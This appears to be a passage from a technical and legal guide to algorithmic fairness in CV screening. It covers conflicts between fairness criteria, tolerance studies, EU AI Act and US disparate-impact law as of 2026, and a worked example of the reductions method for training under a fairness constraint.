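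If the scores are exactly calibrated and the company allows each pair of averages to differ by up to 5 percentage points, the equation in the third step implies that qualified applicants must average at least 0.85 in A and 0.80 in B. A tolerance of 10 points lowers these minimums to 0.70 and 0.60. The three-score model just meets the lower minimum in A (0.715) but falls far short in B (0.43). A tolerance therefore helps mainly when the model already predicts well in both groups.

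### When demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds whenever base rates differ, unless the model is useless. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their selection rates is

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

For the CV model this is 0.2 × 0.7, which gives the 14-point gap. The expression is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean the model selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. The gap grows as the model improves, and for a perfect model it equals the difference in base rates.

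Predictive parity is easier to combine with demographic parity. The share of a group that is both selected and qualified equals the selection rate times the PPV, and also the base rate times the TPR. If two groups have equal selection rates and PPVs, their TPRs are therefore inversely proportional to their base rates. For example, the company could select 200 people from each group, including 160 qualified applicants from each. Both selection rates would be 20% and both PPVs 80%, but the model would select 40% of A's qualified applicants and 80% of B's.

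This arrangement becomes impossible if both groups must also have the same false omission rate, which is the share of rejected people who are qualified. In the example, that rate is 30% for A (240 of 800) and 5% for B (40 of 800). A group's base rate is the average of its predictive value and its false omission rate, weighted by the shares of people selected and rejected. If all of these are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too.

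For scores, the conflict between parity and calibration follows from the second step of the proof. A calibrated model gives each group an average score equal to its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores.

| Criteria required together | What is possible when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only a model that selects nobody wrongly (or nobody correctly) |
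| Calibration and equal average scores for positives and for negatives | Only perfect prediction |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only a model that selects positives and negatives at the same rate |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Possible, with a lower true positive rate in the group with the higher base rate |
| Demographic parity, predictive parity and equal false omission rates | Impossible |
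| Calibration and equal average scores for whole groups | Impossible |

### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a team that needs calibrated scores can sometimes also equalise the error that does more harm, but the method is hard to defend. They measure errors by average scores, so the false positive rate is y and the false negative rate is 1 − x. For any calibrated model, each rate determines the other through the equation p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y, which gives each group a line of possible error rates. A team can choose a point on each group's line to match one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two, but it cannot match a second unless prediction is perfect.

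A team that cannot improve predictions for the group with the higher error can equalize error only by making predictions worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, and the researchers prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error.

Suppose the company wants the three-score model to give qualified applicants the same average score in both groups. A's average would have to fall from 0.715 to B's 0.43, so the company would have to replace the scores of about 90% of A's applicants with 0.4. Unqualified applicants in A would then average 0.38 instead of 0.19, while those in B would stay at 0.14. Equalising the averages for qualified applicants would therefore widen the gap between the groups' unqualified applicants from about 5 points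 to 24.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. In predicting incomes above $50,000, they could equalise false negative rates for women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. In predicting heart conditions among 906 adults, they equalised a weighted sum of errors for middle-aged and older patients with little added error, because the sums were already nearly equal. For COMPAS, they could not equalise false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such high average scores that even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have raised the white false positive rate to the same level.

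The paper advises choosing either calibration or equal error rates in practice. It also notes that COMPAS would benefit most from more accurate predictions for Black defendants, through more data or more informative features. Where a team can get such data, collecting it is a better use of effort than the coin tosses.

### How much room a tolerance leaves

Exact equality is rarely required. The company in the CV example allows true positive rates to differ by 5 points, and it could set similar tolerances for the other measures. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that such tolerances make the impossibility results much less restrictive in practice.

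The analysis starts with equal accuracy (the share of decisions that are correct), because it allows an exact formula. Every possible pair of false positive and false negative rates can be drawn as a point in a square. Suppose the base rates of two groups differ by d, and their accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates may each differ by at most t, where t is no more than half of d. The share of the square that can satisfy all three limits is then 4t/d − 4t²/d². With t = 5 points and d = 20 points, this is 75%. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the square includes bad models, such as tossing a coin for each applicant, which has error rates of 50% and easily meets the limits.

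Predictive value has no such formula, so Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the combinations of rates that work, in steps of one percentage point. The total over all pairs of base rates rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both were close to 50%.

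The CV model is near this limit, and it could keep the gap between A and B within 5 percentage points on all three criteria. It would need to select 40 unqualified applicants from B instead of 80, while still selecting the same 160 qualified ones. Its true positive rates would stay at 80% for both groups, its false positive rates would be 10% for A and 5% for B, and its predictive values would be 84% for A and 80% for B. But an unqualified applicant from A would be twice as likely to be selected as one from B, because a tolerance in percentage points can permit a large ratio when the rates are low.

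Bell and colleagues then tested, in each of five real data sets, whether they could select people so that 30% of those selected were wrong choices and the error rates and predictive values stayed close enough across groups. The results below show what share of the people in each data set such a selection could include.

| Task and groups | Base rates | Workable selection sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, women and men | 44% and 49% | All sizes tested |
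| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban pupils | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian German exam, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | None |

The last row shows that a small difference in base rates doesn't guarantee a small conflict between the criteria. The rates are only 6 points apart, but one is two and a half times the other. The problem is usually harder for groups defined by both race and sex, because their base rates tend to differ more than those of groups defined by either attribute alone.

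Finding these selections required knowing the labels. A model must choose without them and may not be able to identify the right people. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) tested what a trained model can achieve. The method works out which pairs of true and false positive rates (the operating characteristics) the model's scores can deliver in each group. It then finds the most accurate pairs that meet all the limits and adjusts the decisions to match, partly at random.

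The tests applied a tolerance of 5 percentage points to selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values all at once. They used COMPAS data with two groups and American census survey data on income with five groups. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and each gap is the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points.

| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Income, before | Income, after |
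|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Gap in selection rates | 28 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap in predictive values | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Gap in false omission rates (no limit set) | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

The method comes close to satisfying four criteria that cannot all hold exactly. Jiang and Dobriban set a 5-point limit on the gap in predictive values, but they generously count a 7-point gap as a success because it is within two standard deviations of that limit. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it seems. By ProPublica's counts, predicting that none of the Black and white defendants will reoffend would be right 53% of the time, so the COMPAS model loses about half of its advantage over that guess. Even a version with access to the test labels reached only 62% accuracy, which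 suggests that the constraints caused most of the loss.

The gap in false omission rates, which had no limit, widened the most. When Jiang and Dobriban limited that gap to 5 points, they often found no solution. They then allowed gaps of 10 points and required only similar true positive rates, predictive values and false omission rates on the income data. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 9 points to 57. A few criteria can thus be met together within modest tolerances, but differences between groups tend to reappear in the measures left unconstrained.

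### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

These conflicts matter only if the criteria are worth satisfying. Corbett-Davies and Goel think most of them are not, and read the impossibility theorems as conflicts between flawed definitions. Their objection, that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, applies especially to the false positive rate. The three-score model selects everyone with a score of at least 0.5, including 105 of A's 600 unqualified applicants, which is a false positive rate of 17.5%. If another 600 people from A with no relevant skills applied and the model rejected them all, the rate would drop to 8.75%, even though the decisions about existing applicants would stay the same.

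Corbett-Davies and Goel propose judging each decision by its costs and benefits instead. Detention is worthwhile when the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold is 50% for every group. Equalising error rates would generally require different thresholds, so a court would release some people from one group while detaining lower-risk people from the other. The two add that most violent offenders know their victims, so the harm from releasing higher-risk members of a group falls mostly on their own community. They accept that costs may differ between groups. For example, detaining a Black defendant might do more social damage, which could justify a separate threshold.

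The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using an example with no social history. People in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the marked chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. Hedden argues that this is perfectly fair to everyone, since the predictor uses the only relevant fact and ignores the room. But if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the predictor can violate every common statistical criterion except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of those other criteria is necessary for fairness.

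The three-score model is such a case if "qualified" means "lands heads". Each of its scores is exactly right, yet its true positive rates, false positive rates (17.5% and 10%) and predictive values differ between the groups.

*People Are Not Coins* (2022), by Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, replies that the mark on a coin describes that coin, whereas a model usually predicts what a person will do from data about other people who resemble them. They consider this difference morally important, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. Benjamin Eva's *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022) proposes a different criterion, under which the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. Every calibrated model meets this criterion, by the second step of the proof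 above, so it does not add to the conflicts.

Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it applies less well to models of people, because nobody knows a defendant's true risk. Scores can be right on average and still miss qualified people whom a better test would identify, and a gap in true positive rates is one of the few visible signs of this. A team that finds such a gap should investigate the features and the outcome label before changing the thresholds or dismissing the gap as a product of the base rates.

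### Conflicts between criteria and the cost in accuracy

The impossibility theorems concern conflicts between fairness criteria, which people often confuse with a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The theorems do not involve accuracy. They hold for poor models as well as good ones, and giving up accuracy does not generally resolve the conflicts. Better prediction often eases them because there are fewer errors to distribute among groups, but it worsens the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

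In experiments by Jiang and Dobriban, a comparison method that enforced only demographic parity barely reduced accuracy but widened the gap in predictive values, which a team that checked only accuracy would have missed. On the COMPAS data, the method cut the gap in selection rates from 28 points to 6 and lowered accuracy by one point, from 68% to 67%, but the gap in predictive values rose from 7 points to 15. On the income data, accuracy again fell by one point, while the gap in predictive values rose from 23 points to 35.

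The loss of accuracy also varies more than the theorems might suggest. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others on four public-policy problems, where equalising false negative rates did not reduce predictive value. They suggest limited places as one reason, because a programme that can serve only the highest-scoring people needs the model to be right only about them. Other methods they cite improved both fairness and accuracy, which is possible only when the original model was not the most accurate one the data allowed.

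Any such comparison also assumes that the label is right. If recruiters undervalued applicants from B in the past, a model that selects more of them will lose measured accuracy even if its decisions are better. The theorems apply to whatever label the team chooses. A better label can change the size of a conflict by changing the base rates, but it removes the conflict only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts the new label perfectly.

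## What the law requires and what it forbids

The impossibility theorems rule out some combinations of fairness criteria, and the law narrows the remaining choice only a little. European Union law mostly regulates how a team works: what it must examine, which data it may use and what it must write down. US law mainly concerns results and whether the company can justify them, and it limits how far a team may use group membership to improve those results. Neither requires equalized odds or calibration by name. Even the word "fairness" has no clear meaning in EU law on AI, according to the abstract of a paper by Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer (Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026).

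### The EU's duty to look for bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Under Article 10, the provider (the company that develops the system) must examine its data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Separate articles require documentation and logs. Article 10 sets no metric or tolerance, so a provider cannot tell from it whether a 14-point gap in selection rates is acceptable.

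These duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as CV screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it later, so a private employer could keep using an old, unmodified model. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

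Ordinary discrimination law already applies to all of these systems. EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes two decisions about job adverts on Facebook. The Dutch human rights institute found in February 2025 that Facebook's method of delivering the adverts was discriminatory, and the French equality regulator agreed in October. In France, adverts for preschool teachers went to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics only 6% of the time, although neither targeted a particular sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithm simply looks for the people most interested.

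### Sensitive data for finding and correcting bias

The people who test a model need to know each applicant's group, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The amended AI Act allows an exception in its new Article 4a, where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must meet all of these conditions:

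- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
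- The company records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Sex and age are not special categories, so a comparison of women and men needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR.

Before July 2026, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these can cause bias too, and gave the example of tools that assess applications for permits and licences. Article 4a expressly creates no duty for the newly included companies to look for bias. Orrick misleadingly applies this to the whole amendment, although providers of high-risk systems will still have a duty under Article 10. The exception applies before that duty begins so that providers can prepare. A company developing a CV model may already use data on ethnic origin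 under these conditions, and will have to examine its data for bias from December 2027.

The conditions make auditing harder. The CV company promised that someone outside the team could rebuild both confusion tables for any past month, which requires a record of each applicant's group. If the groups are ethnic, the company must eventually delete those records, and the ban on access by other parties appears to exclude an outside auditor. The company could give an auditor the totals, but the auditor could not check them against the records. A team that wants both fairness testing and outside checks needs legal advice before it collects the data.

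### The draft European standard on bias

A technical standard is meant to supply much of the detail that Article 10 lacks. European standards are voluntary, but under the Act a high-risk system is presumed to comply with the relevant requirements if it meets a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. The EU cited the first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month.

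DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, gives the scope. The document covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the choice of algorithm. According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to take four steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
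2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify it.
3. Fix the tolerances before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The provider has to show that the system is acceptable and must test both the data and the system's output. Testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. For CV screening, the provider would have to check whom the model selects, but not whom the employer eventually hires.

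The company's requirement already contains a metric (the true positive rate) and a tolerance (5 points). A bias profile would also need to state the risk they address, which is that the model overlooks qualified applicants from group B. Another risk is that recruiters come to distrust the model's selections from B, which calls for a limit on the gap in predictive values. Metrics chosen for different risks can therefore conflict, and the draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all metrics at once. The current CV model would meet a 5-point tolerance on true positive rates but not on predictive values.

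A provider can still choose generous tolerances, even if it has to fix them in advance. The scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so the companies' specification helps determine which biases count. Napolitano also objects that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, and that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. A rejected applicant would have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. Her criticism is fair, but a regulator that has the metric and tolerance in writing can at least hold the provider to them.

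### The disparate-impact test in the United States

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded many more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work.

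Congress wrote the test for employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A court works through three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact on a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

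A less discriminatory alternative to a written exam might be an interview or a different exam, while for a model it might be a different threshold, a different set of features or another model trained on the same data. An employer can compare hundreds of these model alternatives with little effort before release, and an opposing expert can do the same during a lawsuit if a court grants access. A team that kept no record of the alternatives it tried will struggle to defend its choice.

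Age discrimination law is less strict with employers. They can defend a practice by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age, and they do not have to adopt the least discriminatory option.

### Where the test still applies

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order changes what federal agencies do, but it cannot repeal statutes or stop private lawsuits under them.

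The largest change is in credit. Since 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test effective 21 July 2026 and added a statement that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal.

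In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act does not cover disparate impact, because it prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes and does not mention effects. The Supreme Court has looked for language about effects when deciding whether other laws cover disparate impact, but it has never ruled on this one. The CFPB's argument from the text is serious, but the history against it is unusually explicit. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the rule, adds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for 50 years.

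The courts may yet reject the rule. The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations sued over it in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A lender that stops testing for disparate impact now is relying on the courts to uphold the rule.

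The change also has limits. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and the Act applies to home loans as well as rentals and sales. A model that prices mortgages therefore still has to meet the test, while a model that prices car loans may have to meet it only under state law. For hiring, the three steps remain in the statute even if the four-fifths rule is dropped.

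States can require more than federal law does. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact regulation in December 2025 covering employment, housing and home lending. State officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders.

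Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. In May 2026, before that duty took effect, the state replaced it with disclosure duties that start in January 2027. These may help a rejected applicant find out that a model was involved, but they don't limit differences in outcomes between groups. Employers in Colorado must still comply with federal employment law.

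### When correcting a model becomes disparate treatment

When a US team finds a gap between groups, the worse-off group may sue for disparate impact if the team leaves the gap, and people who lose out may sue for disparate treatment if the team uses group membership to close it.

The city of New Haven ran into this problem with promotion exams for firefighters. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that an employer that takes a race-based decision to avoid disparate-impact liability needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and that the gap in pass rates was not enough. The city also needed strong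 evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

Critics of disparate-impact law think it pushes companies towards illegal discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association made this argument when it sued New Jersey in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says that under the state's rule a claimant can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The association argues that the safest course for a lender is then to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

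Defenders of the test reply that it prohibits only practices without a legitimate justification, so a company with a sound model need not balance its results by race. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court added that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. In *Inclusive Communities*, it upheld disparate-impact claims but warned against numerical quotas and favoured race-neutral remedies. The critics' argument is stronger against New Jersey's rule, as the association describes it, than against the federal test, because the federal test requires the claimant to produce the less discriminatory alternative.

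The legal risk of using group membership depends largely on when the team uses it. The risk is lowest in testing, because measuring a gap changes nobody's result. Getting the data is often the harder problem. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, so many lenders estimate race from names and addresses. Test results can also become evidence in a lawsuit, but a company that never tested will struggle to show that it looked for alternatives.

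Whether designers may use group membership during training is disputed. Under a fairness constraint, the algorithm uses each past applicant's group to set the model's weights, but the finished model never receives a new applicant's group. Two people with identical CVs get the same score whatever their race, and training the model this way resembles designing a test in advance, which *Ricci* allows. An opponent can answer that the team chose the weights because of their effect on racial groups, and that some applicants lost a place as a result. This objection is strongest against a constraint that fixes selection rates, which looks like a quota, weaker against a limit on the gap in true positive rates, and weakest against choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. The Supreme Court's decisions concern exams and housing policies, so a designer has to reason by analogy.

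Using group membership to make a decision is the clearest case of disparate treatment. The 1991 amendments prohibit employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Greater accuracy does not justify using group membership. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a Los Angeles employer from charging women more for their pensions, even though women live longer on average. A hiring model therefore cannot take sex as an input, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend for predicting reoffending, and an employer cannot equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each race.

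US lenders used to have a limited exception that let them reserve loans for a disadvantaged group through special-purpose credit programmes. The 2026 rule bars lenders from defining such programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

In the EU, too, permission to process sensitive data is not permission to treat people differently. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ended an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different prices. Article 4a is much more useful for testing and training models than for making decisions, because a company must delete the data after correcting the bias and so cannot consult it for each new applicant.

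### The CV model under these rules

Suppose that A and B are racial groups and the company is in the United States. The model satisfies equalized odds, but a court starts with selection rates, and their ratio of 0.63 is well below four-fifths. The gap is also too large to attribute to chance. If two groups of 1,000 were equally likely to be selected, their rates would differ by more than about 4 points only one time in 20, and here they differ by 14. A claimant would probably get past the first step.

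The company would then have to show that the model's selections are related to the job, which equal error rates do not prove. It needs evidence that its label, such as passing a work test, reflects what the job requires, and that the model predicts the label. The second is easy to show, since the qualified share rises from 40% of applicants to 84% of those selected in A, and from 20% to 67% in B. The defence is weak if "qualified" only means that past recruiters liked similar people.

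At the third step, the claimant might propose a lower threshold for everyone. Suppose it would select 90% of the qualified and 35% of the unqualified applicants in each group. The table compares this with lowering the threshold only for group B.

| Option | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Group used at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 380 | 240 | 0.63 | No |
| Lower threshold for everyone | 570 | 460 | 0.81 | No |
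| Lower threshold for B only | 380 | 304 | 0.80 | Yes |

The last option gives the recruiter only 64 more CVs to read, but it uses a different cutoff for each race, which the 1991 amendments prohibit if the model's score counts as an employment test. Lowering the threshold for everyone adds 410 CVs, 60 of them from qualified applicants. Whether this serves the company's needs equally well depends on how long the extra CVs take to read. At five minutes each, they would take about 34 hours, a modest amount of time for a large employer filling many posts.

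The company should set that threshold before applications arrive, while it is still designing the procedure. If it changed the threshold after seeing the results by race, its position would be closer to New Haven's. The company would still have a better defence than the city did, because every applicant the model had selected would stay selected.

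## Training a model under a fairness constraint

Moving the decision threshold does not change a model's scores. A team can instead train the model under a limit on differences between groups, so that the algorithm searches for the most accurate model that meets the limit.

### Minimising error within limits

In ordinary training, an algorithm searches a family of possible models, such as every way of weighting the features of a CV, for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. If h(X) = 1 means that model h selects an applicant with features X, and Y is the label, the task is to

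minimise err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

The formula does not mention groups, so the algorithm will accept any gap between them to avoid one more mistake. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, add a condition:

minimise err(h) subject to Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here μ(h) is a list of averages, such as each group's selection rate, and c is a list of tolerances. M is a table of numbers that determines which averages to compare. For demographic parity between groups A and B, M has four rows.

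| Requirement | Rate in A | Rate in B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A not too high | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A not too low | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B not too high | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B not too low | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each row's weighted sum of the three rates must not exceed c. The CV model selects 38% of group A, 24% of group B and 31% overall, so the four sums are 7, −7, −7 and 7 points. Each row compares a group's rate with the overall rate, so limiting the gap between two equally large groups to 5 points means setting c to 2.5 points. The CV model exceeds this limit in the first and last rows.

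Equalized odds uses the same four rows twice, once among qualified applicants and once among unqualified ones. For each group a and each label y:

−c ≤ E[h(X) | G = a, Y = y] − E[h(X) | Y = y] ≤ c

E stands for the average, and the average of h(X) is a selection rate. Equal opportunity keeps only the four rows for qualified applicants.

Predictive parity and calibration do not fit this form, because each average must be taken over a set of people fixed before training. Predictive value is an average over the people selected, and that group depends on the model. For the same reason, mixing two models does not average their predictive values, as the method requires. Suppose one model selects 100 people, 90 of them qualified, and another selects 400, 200 of them qualified. A company that uses each model half the time gets a selection rate halfway between the two, but a predictive value of 58%,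 not the 70% midpoint.

A fixed floor does fit, however. To require that at least 75% of the people selected in each group are qualified, a team can write

E[h(X) × (0.75 − Y) | G = a] ≤ 0

This average is over the whole group. Each selected person contributes −0.25 if qualified and 0.75 if unqualified. For the CV model, the total is −35 in group A, which satisfies the constraint, and +20 in group B, which violates it.

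### The reductions algorithm

Most training software has no place to enter Mμ(h) ≤ c, but much of it accepts weights, which make a mistake on one case count for more than a mistake on another. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the constrained problem to a series of weighted ones, which is why they call their method a reduction. It begins by putting a price λ on each requirement, which gives a formula known as the Lagrangian:

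L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ λₖ × (amount by which h exceeds tolerance k)

The algorithm treats training as a game between two players. A learner chooses a model to minimize L, and a second player chooses the penalty weights, which total at most B, to maximize L. The second player increases L by putting more weight on the requirements that the learner violates. When neither player can do better by changing its choice, the learner's solution is close to the most accurate one that meets the requirements.

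The rounds go as follows:

1. The price-setter starts with equal prices. "A not too high" and "A not too low" then cancel out, so the first round is ordinary training.
2. The learner converts the prices into weights and trains a model on the weighted data.
3. The price-setter measures by how much the model exceeds each tolerance, multiplies this by a step size η, and adds it to a running total θₖ for that requirement.
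4. The new price is λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), so prices rise quickly for requirements that the models keep breaking.
5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither could gain more than a small amount ν against the other's average play.

The result is a randomised classifier, a mixture of all the models trained during the process. For each new applicant, the system draws one of the models at random and uses its decision.

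### A round worked by hand

Suppose the company allows a gap of 5 points between the groups (c = 2.5 points), and the learner can use the group as an input. The first round produces the model with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which selects 45% of A and 20% of B, 12.5 points above and below the overall rate. The requirements that A's rate not be too high and B's not be too low are each violated by 10 points, and the other two are met with 15 points to spare. With the bound B = 2 and the step size η = 1, each violated requirement gets a penalty weight of about 0.45, and each of the others gets about 0.35. Subtracting each group's "too low" weight from its "too high" weight gives a signed multiplier of about +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B.

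Agarwal and colleagues' cost formula turns these into costs for each past applicant. Rejecting someone costs 1 if they are qualified and 0 otherwise. Selecting someone from group G costs

(1 if unqualified, 0 if qualified) + λ_G/p_G − (λ_A + λ_B)

where p_G is the group's share of the data. The groups are equally large and the multipliers add up to zero, so the adjustment is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. An applicant's training weight is the difference between the two costs.

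| Past applicant | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Unqualified, A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qualified, B | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Unqualified, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With these weights, wrongly selecting someone counts for more than wrongly rejecting them in A, and for less in B. Selecting an applicant is now worthwhile only if their chance of being qualified is above 0.6 in A or 0.4 in B. The second model therefore drops the 150 applicants from A with a score of 0.5. The selection rates become 30% in A and 20% in B. Accuracy stays at 84% because exactly half of the dropped applicants were qualified.

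The gap is still 10 points, so the multipliers keep rising. After ten rounds they pass 0.4, and selecting someone from A adds a penalty of over 0.8, which outweighs even a 90% chance of being qualified. The learner then switches to a third model, which selects nobody from A and everybody from B. This model is right about only 40% of applicants, but the solution has to use it occasionally. Using the second model 21 times in 22 and the third once in 22 gives selection rates of 28.6% for A and 23.6% for B, exactly 5 points apart, with an accuracy of 82%.

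The third model is so extreme because the example has only three scores. With finely graded scores, the models in the mixture would differ much less. Setting B = 2 keeps the arithmetic easy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture exceeds its tolerances by at most about (1 + 2ν)/B, plus sampling error, so a guarantee to within one percentage point needs a B of about 100. The maximum number of rounds the algorithm might need grows with the square of B.

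### Explaining a random decision

A mixture is hard to defend to the person it affects. In the example, an applicant from A with a score of 0.9 has a 21 in 22 chance of selection. If she is rejected, the reason is that the system happened to draw a model that rejects everyone in her group. An identical CV submitted a minute later would probably have succeeded. The company must also record which model it drew for each applicant, or nobody can reproduce the decision.

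Randomness can serve fairness. Individual fairness, for example, requires it near the decision threshold. But a mixture of models uses a random draw to meet the constraint on group totals, and that draw can affect people far from the threshold.

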